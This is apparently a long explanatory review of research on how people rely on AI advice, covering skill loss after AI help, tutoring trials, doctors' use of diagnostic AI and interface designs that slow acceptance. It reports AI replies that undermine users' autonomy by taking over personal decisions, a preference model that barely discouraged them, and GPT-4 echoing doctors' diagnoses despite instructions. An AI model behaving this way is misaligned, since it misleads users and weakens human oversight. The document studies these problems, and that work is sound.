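Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. They stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. Users who regret sending a message know something went wrong, but a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who holds it. User ratings are therefore least useful for detecting false beliefs, which were the most common harm the researchers found.

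Users may also have approved because they had received good help. Someone who can't find the words to end a relationship may be grateful for a draft, and choosing to accept one can be an exercise of autonomy. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in "the vast majority of cases". The study measured risks and not benefits, so it can't confirm this. If it is true, though, an assistant that answered every such request by asking users to reflect on their own values would be frustrating and rather paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to do so.

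They then tested whether training would reward these replies. Developers often train a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would like them, and use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt an AI into taking over, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. So this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not reward taking over, but it did little to discourage it. The test used artificial prompts, and the AI that judged the replies sometimes classified similar ones differently.

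The timing of the ratings may matter as much as who gives them. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people who copied an AI's text enjoyed the first task more but were less satisfied after the next one. A thumbs up records only the first reaction. If Anthropic asked users again a few weeks later, it could learn which of them were still glad of the advice and which regretted it. However, users who still held a false belief would presumably give another thumbs up.

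## Giving up sooner once the AI is gone

Shaw and Nave measured how well people reasoned while they had a chatbot. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether using one also changes how people work after it is taken away. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

### Three experiments that took the AI away

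In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which got harder from sums like 3/5 + 1/4. A little over half had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone worked on the last three problems without AI. People could skip any problem, and neither skips nor wrong answers affected their pay, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

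The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and fixed some problems in the design. In the third, 201 people read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three without it. An answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
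|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The exclusion rule in the first experiment probably inflated the gap. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from GPT-5.

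That difference could explain much of the gap. If both groups started with the same share of people who would have failed alone, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group were there only because of the AI. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 would have solved about 75%, and the whole gap would vanish. The 44 probably solved some, so the rule may explain only part of the gap, but the first experiment can't establish an effect by itself.

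In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. The exclusions now removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (d = 0.20, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). This time, the group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples and disappeared at the same point as GPT-5.

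The largest experiment therefore only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title that AI reduces persistence. The reading experiment supports it better, with significant differences in both solving (p = 0.007) and skipping (p = 0.008).

### Less persistence or less practice?

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping also lowered the solve rate. Dividing the average solve rate by the share of problems attempted gives about 79% for the AI group and 83% for the others in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the third. People who had lost the AI therefore seem to have attempted fewer problems and made more mistakes on those they attempted.

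Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have watched an AI solve problems in seconds, working without it feels slower and harder. They also think people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

A simpler explanation for the fraction scores is practice. By the end, people without AI had worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand, while many in the AI group had done few or none. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared earlier in both experiments. Someone who had worked it out the first time was better prepared than someone who had copied 11/20 from the AI. If practice is the main reason for the gap, the AI replaced work that would have improved people's ability, but didn't damage the ability they already had.

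Practice explains the reading results less well, because five questions can hardly improve an adult's reading, though they could help people get used to the format, which barely varied. People may simply have been annoyed at losing a tool that gave instant answers, much as people in Lee and colleagues' experiment were less satisfied with their own writing after copying an AI's. Participants also earned $3.40 whether or not they skipped questions, so they had little reason to struggle with fractions. They might persist longer with a tax return or a song.

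### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used GPT-5.

| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Solved | Skipped | Solve rate compared with own first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
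| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked the AI for hints did about as well as those who never had access to it, so the harm seems to come from asking for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have both asked for answers and skipped more problems later. The groups scored similarly on the first test, but that test had three easy problems, which is a poor measure of patience.

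The table contains evidence that the groups differed in ways other than how they used the AI. The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than the 277 who never had it, and AI use can't explain that gap because neither group used it. People who turn down ready-made answers are probably more interested in fractions or better at them, and a similar difference could separate people who ask for hints from people who ask for answers.

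The 11-point fall among people who asked for answers doesn't show that they got worse at fractions either, because the final test was harder. The first test had one-step problems, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three final problems had several steps. People without AI kept up with the increase in difficulty, perhaps because they had practised.

### Creative tasks after AI coaching

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people to get either answers or guidance. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) did this with creative tasks in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. In their first experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre or a bottle. During three two-minute rounds, GPT-4o gave some people seven ready-made ideas per object and others seven general strategies for finding ideas. The rest had no AI. Everyone then played the video game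 Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without AI.

In this last round, the ideas of people who had received strategies were less original than those of people who had never had AI (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more similar to one another (p = 0.017). People who had received ready-made ideas did not differ detectably from those without AI on either measure.

The second experiment used word puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). 640 people worked on three puzzles. Some received GPT-4o's answers, some received lists of related words from it, and the rest had no AI. On two further puzzles without AI, people who had received the lists solved 10.6 percentage points fewer than the group that had never had AI (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had received answers did about as well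 as that group.

Kumar and colleagues warn that AI help in general may hinder independent creativity, but they found clear harm only from the coaching, which is roughly the opposite of what the fraction experiment suggests about hints. However, the coaching was not very good. People had to read a block of text against the clock and couldn't reply to it, whereas the chatbot in Maier and colleagues' question mode responded to each person's own idea. People who saw ready-made ideas also seem to have ignored many of them, so they may not have relied on the AI enough to struggle without it.

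The puzzle result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats each person's two final answers as if they came from different people. Still, calling a tool a coach evidently doesn't guarantee that people will do better once it is gone.

### Learning a new skill on the job

Most adults have already learned fractions, but people at work also use AI for things they have never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

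The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI (d = 0.74, p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, while 4.15 out of 27 is about 15. The researchers checked screen recordings to make sure that the group without AI had not used it. In two of their pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI had done so anyway.

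The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, while those with AI ran into a median of one. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

Shen and Tamkin also grouped the AI users by how they used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The gap resembles the one between answers and hints in the fraction experiment. It also has the same weakness, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people, who had the assistant write the code and then asked it about that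 code.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but argues that engineers are paid to deliver working code and that those who work faster also get more chances to learn. The AI group's quiz scores were about three quarters as high as the others', so if learning added up from task to task, AI users would need to complete roughly a third more tasks to learn as much. They did not work that much faster in the experiment. Goedecke attributes this to the people who retyped code, and puts the speed-up among the remaining AI users at 25%.

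Learning probably doesn't accumulate that simply from task to task, because someone who never finds out why their code fails may miss the same lesson in the next task. Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was an old model by then. A newer model would probably have saved more time, but it would also have left fewer errors to learn from.

### Why the tutoring trials disagree

Students with access to AI learn more on average than those without it, which suggests that AI does not always replace practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pools 14 other studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Its own experiment also found that AI access raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though the gain faded over time.

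However, results vary widely between trials. In Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, teachers in randomly chosen classes used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Their students' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of students in ordinary lessons. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. It found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

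Teachers in Sierra Leone set the goals, had pairs of students work with Gemini and then led a class discussion. Students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages. In Maryland, students with the tutor participated much less in their course's online learning system (a fall of 0.90 standard deviations). The tutor may have displaced other studying there, whereas the AI in Sierra Leone was part of the lesson.

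Neither trial proves that this is the reason. The Sierra Leone classes also gained tablets or computers, pair work and a new lesson structure, so the AI may account for only part of the gains. Students who were already good at maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. In Maryland, students who asked the tutor questions had less need to search the course site, so lower activity there may not mean less studying. The fall in grades across all courses was smaller (0.29) and not significant at the usual threshold.

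Students who use AI can do better on homework without learning more. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got early access to AI for a course on mathematical proofs scored 2.6 points higher on homework than those who had to wait. They scored 2.5 points lower on an exam without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The reversal was clearer in an earlier school trial by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). Students who practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better while they had it and 17% worse on the exam. A version designed as a tutor caused less harm.

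But restricting access doesn't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam in which good results earned them money. Students with an AI tutor did 0.23 standard deviations better than those with only a textbook. Those who could use the tutor from the start did 0.21 standard deviations better than those who had to read alone first. Following Qin and colleagues' advice to delay AI help would have lowered these students' marks. They had a reason to learn, unlike people paid a flat fee to solve fractions, and someone who wants to understand a subject may ask the AI for explanations even when access is unrestricted.

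### From fifteen minutes to years of use

Because Liu and colleagues assigned AI access at random, their second and third experiments are good evidence that a session of about 15 minutes with AI can make people do worse on the next few problems. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The gap might also have closed after people did a few more fractions by hand.

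The experiments can't show how the effect builds up over time. A 6-point loss after 11 problems doesn't imply a 60-point loss after 110. People who use AI daily might adjust and learn when to work alone, or they might practise less every year. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to settle because controlled trials can't measure learning on the scale at which people use AI, and usage records, which do have that scale, don't show what people learned.

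The closest evidence comes from Rismanchian and colleagues, who used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Its word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, while its interactive graph problems are not. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Response times showed no such fall in supervised placement tests, where students couldn't use AI, so they had probably not just become faster at maths.

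On supervised questions that tested what students remembered, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70% of such questions right, the share would fall to about 64%. The margin of error is wide, with the fall in the odds ranging from 2% to 44%. The researchers also had no record of who used AI. Different students took the tests each quarter, so the data suggest that later students learned less, not that anyone lost a skill they once had.

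Evidence of lasting skill loss comes mostly from older automation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In another study, after endoscopy specialists began using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before, but that study followed them for only a few months.

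### Does the skill matter if the AI is always there?

Few people mind that accountants no longer add up columns by hand, and Scientific American notes that satellite navigation has already eroded people's ability to find their way. If AI is as dependable as a calculator and always available, a test that takes it away measures a situation people will rarely face. This argument works for some skills, since an office worker who converts fractions once a year loses little by asking a chatbot.

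This argument is less convincing when people need the skill to supervise the AI. If the parks employee's skills declined until she caught 30% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, her checks would be half as useful. Finding errors was also the skill in which the programmers with AI fell furthest behind. This concern will weaken as models make fewer mistakes, but it will last longest in work where a single mistake can do serious harm.

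People may also need one skill to learn another. Liu and colleagues point out that students who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do both. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model of education, assumes a labour market in which basic and advanced knowledge keep their value while AI replaces the skills in between. If that assumption is right, people may have little reason to learn the middle skills except to reach the advanced ones, and employers have little reason to pay for the years spent learning the middle ones.

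Persistence would be a more serious loss than any one of these skills, because people also need it for problems that AI can't solve for them, such as repairing a friendship or training for a race. But the experiments measured persistence only on the kind of task the AI had just been doing, so someone who skips a fraction problem after losing access to GPT-5 may still keep working on a difficult painting.

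## Doctors with AI advice: followed when wrong, ignored when right

Doctors need to be good at spotting an AI's errors more than most people do, because a mistake they miss can kill a patient. Medicine is also a good field for testing whether people should keep the final say, because experts can usually agree on the right answer to a case. Researchers can therefore count how often doctors follow wrong advice and how often they ignore right advice.

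### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting GPT-4o's recommendations was optional. Half the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

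| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each case with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who saw the errors.

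However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit doctors missed by not getting correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it. *Do as AI say*, by Gaube and colleagues, had already described doctors' susceptibility to advice from decision aids in 2021.

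Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

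These experiments measure how doctors respond to an AI's errors, but the risk to patients also depends on how often the AI makes them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without an AI whose errors were not deliberately introduced. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those they also got the diagnosis wrong without it. They went from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12.

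The pathologists ended up agreeing with more than three quarters of the AI's errors, mostly because they found the same cases hard. This suggests that over-reliance was not the main problem, but also that supervision by these pathologists would miss most of the AI's errors.

### More right answers ignored than wrong ones followed

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted how often doctors followed wrong advice and how often they ignored right advice from an AI that made its own errors. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI called CORA, and could change their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind the best models of 2026.

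Doctors who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right, and doctors who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. They therefore erred about 35% of the time in both situations. But CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so doctors passed up 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers for bad advice.

The published counts also show how other ways of deciding would have done on the same 736 decisions.

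| Who decides | Right answers, of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Whichever of the two was right | 692 | 94.0% |

A doctor who accepted every answer, like Ben in the 100-case example, would have done better than the average doctor who used judgement. But in 48 decisions, the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. A team that kept the doctor's answer in all 48, and took CORA's advice whenever it was right, would have made less than half as many mistakes as CORA alone.

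Doctors seem to have relied heavily on whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. This usually helped, since supported answers were more often right. But when doctors thought a source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may also have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

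*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents a theory, illustrated by two online experiments that measure how much people and an AI gain by working together. It is sometimes cited as a review showing that under-reliance is more common than over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues' counts and Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments are better evidence for that claim, though both come from particular tasks and models.

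Hemmer and colleagues' theory is more useful for explaining when a person can improve on an AI. The person must either know something that the AI doesn't or be good at different cases. In one experiment, people estimated house prices with the help of a model that was off by $163,080 on average. When they saw only the data the model had, their joint error was $160,095, a difference that could be due to chance. When they also saw a photograph of each house, the error fell to $148,009. In most trials of AI diagnosis, the doctor and the AI read the same text, so the doctor has no extra information about the patient.

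### Doctors with AI against AI alone

In the best-known trial of this kind, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning about written cases, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. About a third of the participants had never used generative AI, which may explain part of the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions, doctors scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer and still did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

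The gap remains with a newer model. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated), 101 generalist doctors in the United States wrote plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and a plan lost points for leaving out good ones or including harmful ones.

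Doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without it, but worse than many AI systems alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested to what they wrote themselves, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone. The doctors therefore contributed useful points that were missing from its suggestions.

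Some of this gap may come from the scoring. A model can write a long list of actions in seconds, while a doctor may leave out routine advice that seems obvious. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading software often counts an implied action as missing. The study therefore supports the claim that doctors wrote less complete plans more strongly than the claim that their patients would have fared worse.

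### Who should answer first?

Goh's group suspected that doctors needed a better way of working with the model, and some of the same researchers later tested one. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 doctors either to see the AI's assessment before giving their own or to answer first and then get the AI's second opinion.

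| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, doctor second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, close to its median score of 89.5%.)

The 75% is the average for the first answers of the 43 doctors who later got a second opinion, so the rise to 82% is a change in the same doctors' answers after they saw the AI's advice. No group looked at the cases again without AI, so some of the rise could come from the second look alone.

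The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026). Answering first did not measurably improve accuracy in this trial, though it may preserve a doctor's independent judgement. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's advice improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

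One reason may be that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's second opinion. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to disregard them, but in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's assessment 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake can make it harder to correct. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams had two AI teammates, and when one of them agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team did not adopt a right answer 64.5% of the time.

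A simple remedy, which Everett and colleagues did not test, would be for the doctor and the AI each to commit to an answer before seeing the other's. The doctor would still practise making a diagnosis, and the AI could not echo the doctor's answer.

Bjerre uses this trial to argue that AI can improve a doctor's judgement while the doctor remains responsible. The rise from 75% to 82% supports that. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either arrangement, though not significantly better, so the trial supports offering doctors AI more strongly than it supports keeping a doctor in the process. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory because it used six written cases and no real patients.

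### What the meta-analyses add

Researchers had noticed the pattern well before these trials. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a measure similar to Cohen's d). The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two brought gains when people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI alone was better. Diagnosis from a written case is a decision task in which the AI now often outperforms the doctor, so the losses in the medical trials fit the pattern.

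In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data and suggested that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical participant made 30 decisions in one session and never found out which were right. Results averaged −0.17 in experiments without this feedback and +0.12 in experiments with it, though neither average is clearly different from zero.

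The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Human-AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when there were explanations but no feedback (−0.31). They tended to do better when there were both (+0.30), but this estimate comes from 24 of the 370 results and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Still, the finding agrees with Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which people given pay and feedback rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers. It also suggests a problem for medicine, since a doctor in an emergency department may never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

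A newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, finds that doctors with an LLM outperform doctors without one on several diagnostic measures. This is compatible with Vaccaro's less optimistic result, because Wang and colleagues compare assisted doctors with unaided ones, while Vaccaro and colleagues compare the combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Many of the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled have a substantial risk of bias.

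### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

Even if doctors can supervise an AI now, using it may make them worse at supervising it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. Before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

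A fall of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and loss of skill is a plausible cause. Doctors who get used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may search less carefully when it is off. But the study was observational and compared two periods, between which other things may have changed. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI, so it could not show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

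A better test would introduce the system at randomly chosen centres first and regularly measure every doctor's detection rate without it. It would also show whether the rate keeps falling or whether regular practice without AI restores it.

### The case for keeping the doctor in charge

A written case leaves out much of what a doctor contributes, because somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts to record. *Beyond autonomy*, an article arguing for AI teammates in medicine, makes this point about AMIE, a Google DeepMind system that surpassed primary care doctors on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations, but in text, with unlimited time and no real patients. At a bedside, the doctor may notice that the patient is confused, frightened or hiding how much they drink, which an AI may not learn from text.

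Doctors also catch errors that an average score hides. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. Cardiologists usually spotted them, and together they and the AI made fewer errors. Many of the hallucinations were mild, but the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A flaw in a widely used model could also affect patients in thousands of hospitals at once, far more than one careless doctor could harm.

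On this view, poor teamwork is a reason to improve it. CORA alone scored 87.5%, but a team that used both parties' knowledge perfectly would have scored 94%. A hospital that removes the doctor gives up the chance to close that gap. The decision may also be hard to reverse, because doctors who stop making diagnoses will lose the ability to take over again.

### The case for letting the AI decide

Patients need the right treatment, whether a doctor or an AI chooses it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors with the final say made 128 mistakes, while the AI, CORA, would have made 92 alone. If the same happened in a clinic, about one patient in 20 would get a wrong answer because a doctor had the final say. CORA was also running on a fairly weak model. With GPT-5, it scored 93.0% on a larger set of questions of the same type, which leaves even fewer errors for a doctor to correct.

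A doctor's approval can also be a poor safeguard. The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed most of the wrong suggestions, and the pathologists shared most of the AI's errors. When an AI works alone, it is at least obvious that somebody needs to test it thoroughly. Approval from a doctor who could not have spotted the error gives false reassurance, and the doctor may also be blamed for the error.

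Better AI should make the problem worse. In the economic model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only when the AI is good enough to help but not good enough to replace the person. Beyond that point, the person's misuse of the AI's advice harms decisions more than their own knowledge improves them, so the AI decides better alone. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two do better together.

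Requiring a doctor's involvement can also harm people who can't see one. Wu and colleagues calculate that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than following the advice of any of the AI systems. They also argue that doctors can't keep reviewing every recommendation as the volume grows. People could instead audit results across many patients, while a second AI reviews each case. In their tests, review by models from different companies worked better than having one company's models check their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision.

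### Testing the doctor's veto

The two arguments partly concern different patients. When the doctor and the AI both read a full written description of the case, the trials give little reason to think that a doctor's veto improves the average decision, and some reason to think it does harm. A doctor who sees the patient in person may have information that changes the answer. None of these trials let an AI decide alone for real patients, so nobody can yet say how often that information outweighs the doctor's mistakes in using advice.

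Hospitals could find out whether the doctor's veto over the AI improves decisions without taking doctors out of the process. They would have to record the AI's recommendation, the doctor's final decision and, where possible, what turned out to be right. The veto is worth keeping in the kinds of cases where doctors who overrule the AI are usually correct. Where they are usually wrong, a hospital that keeps the veto should be able to name some other benefit to patients, such as being able to discuss the decision with the person who made it.

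## Interfaces that make people think before they accept

A doctor's veto can improve on an AI's advice only if the doctor thinks about the advice before accepting it. Cognitive forcing is meant to encourage this by adding a step, such as a delay or a question, before people can accept advice. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis.

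### Three ways to delay an AI's advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. Checking every explanation an AI gives for its suggestions takes effort, and people seem to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Explanations may therefore not help people catch an AI's errors as many developers had hoped. Buçinca and colleagues kept the explanations but changed how people got to them.

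Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, picking both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. (It might miss the rice, say, and suggest replacing the broccoli.)

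In one forcing design, people made both choices before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view. In a third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, because people sometimes resist advice they did not request. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some meals came with no AI help. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

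| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole decision right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, forcing cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% (d = 0.36) and more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient. Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice, and people without AI still did much better on these meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

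Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. That loss could be due to chance, but the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so the loss cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the meals where it was wrong.

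### Who likes forcing, and who benefits

The average scores in this experiment are only weak evidence that people dislike being made to think, though researchers often cite it for that claim. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but no more difficult to work with.

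The evidence for a trade-off between performance and acceptability is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people who performed better tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues take this to mean that the most effective designs are the least acceptable. But people who noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less, whichever design they used.

The benefit may also have depended on need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully right decisions from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among the others, a rise that could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). The gap appeared only when they also had to choose the best replacement, and testing each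 group separately does not establish that their gains differed.

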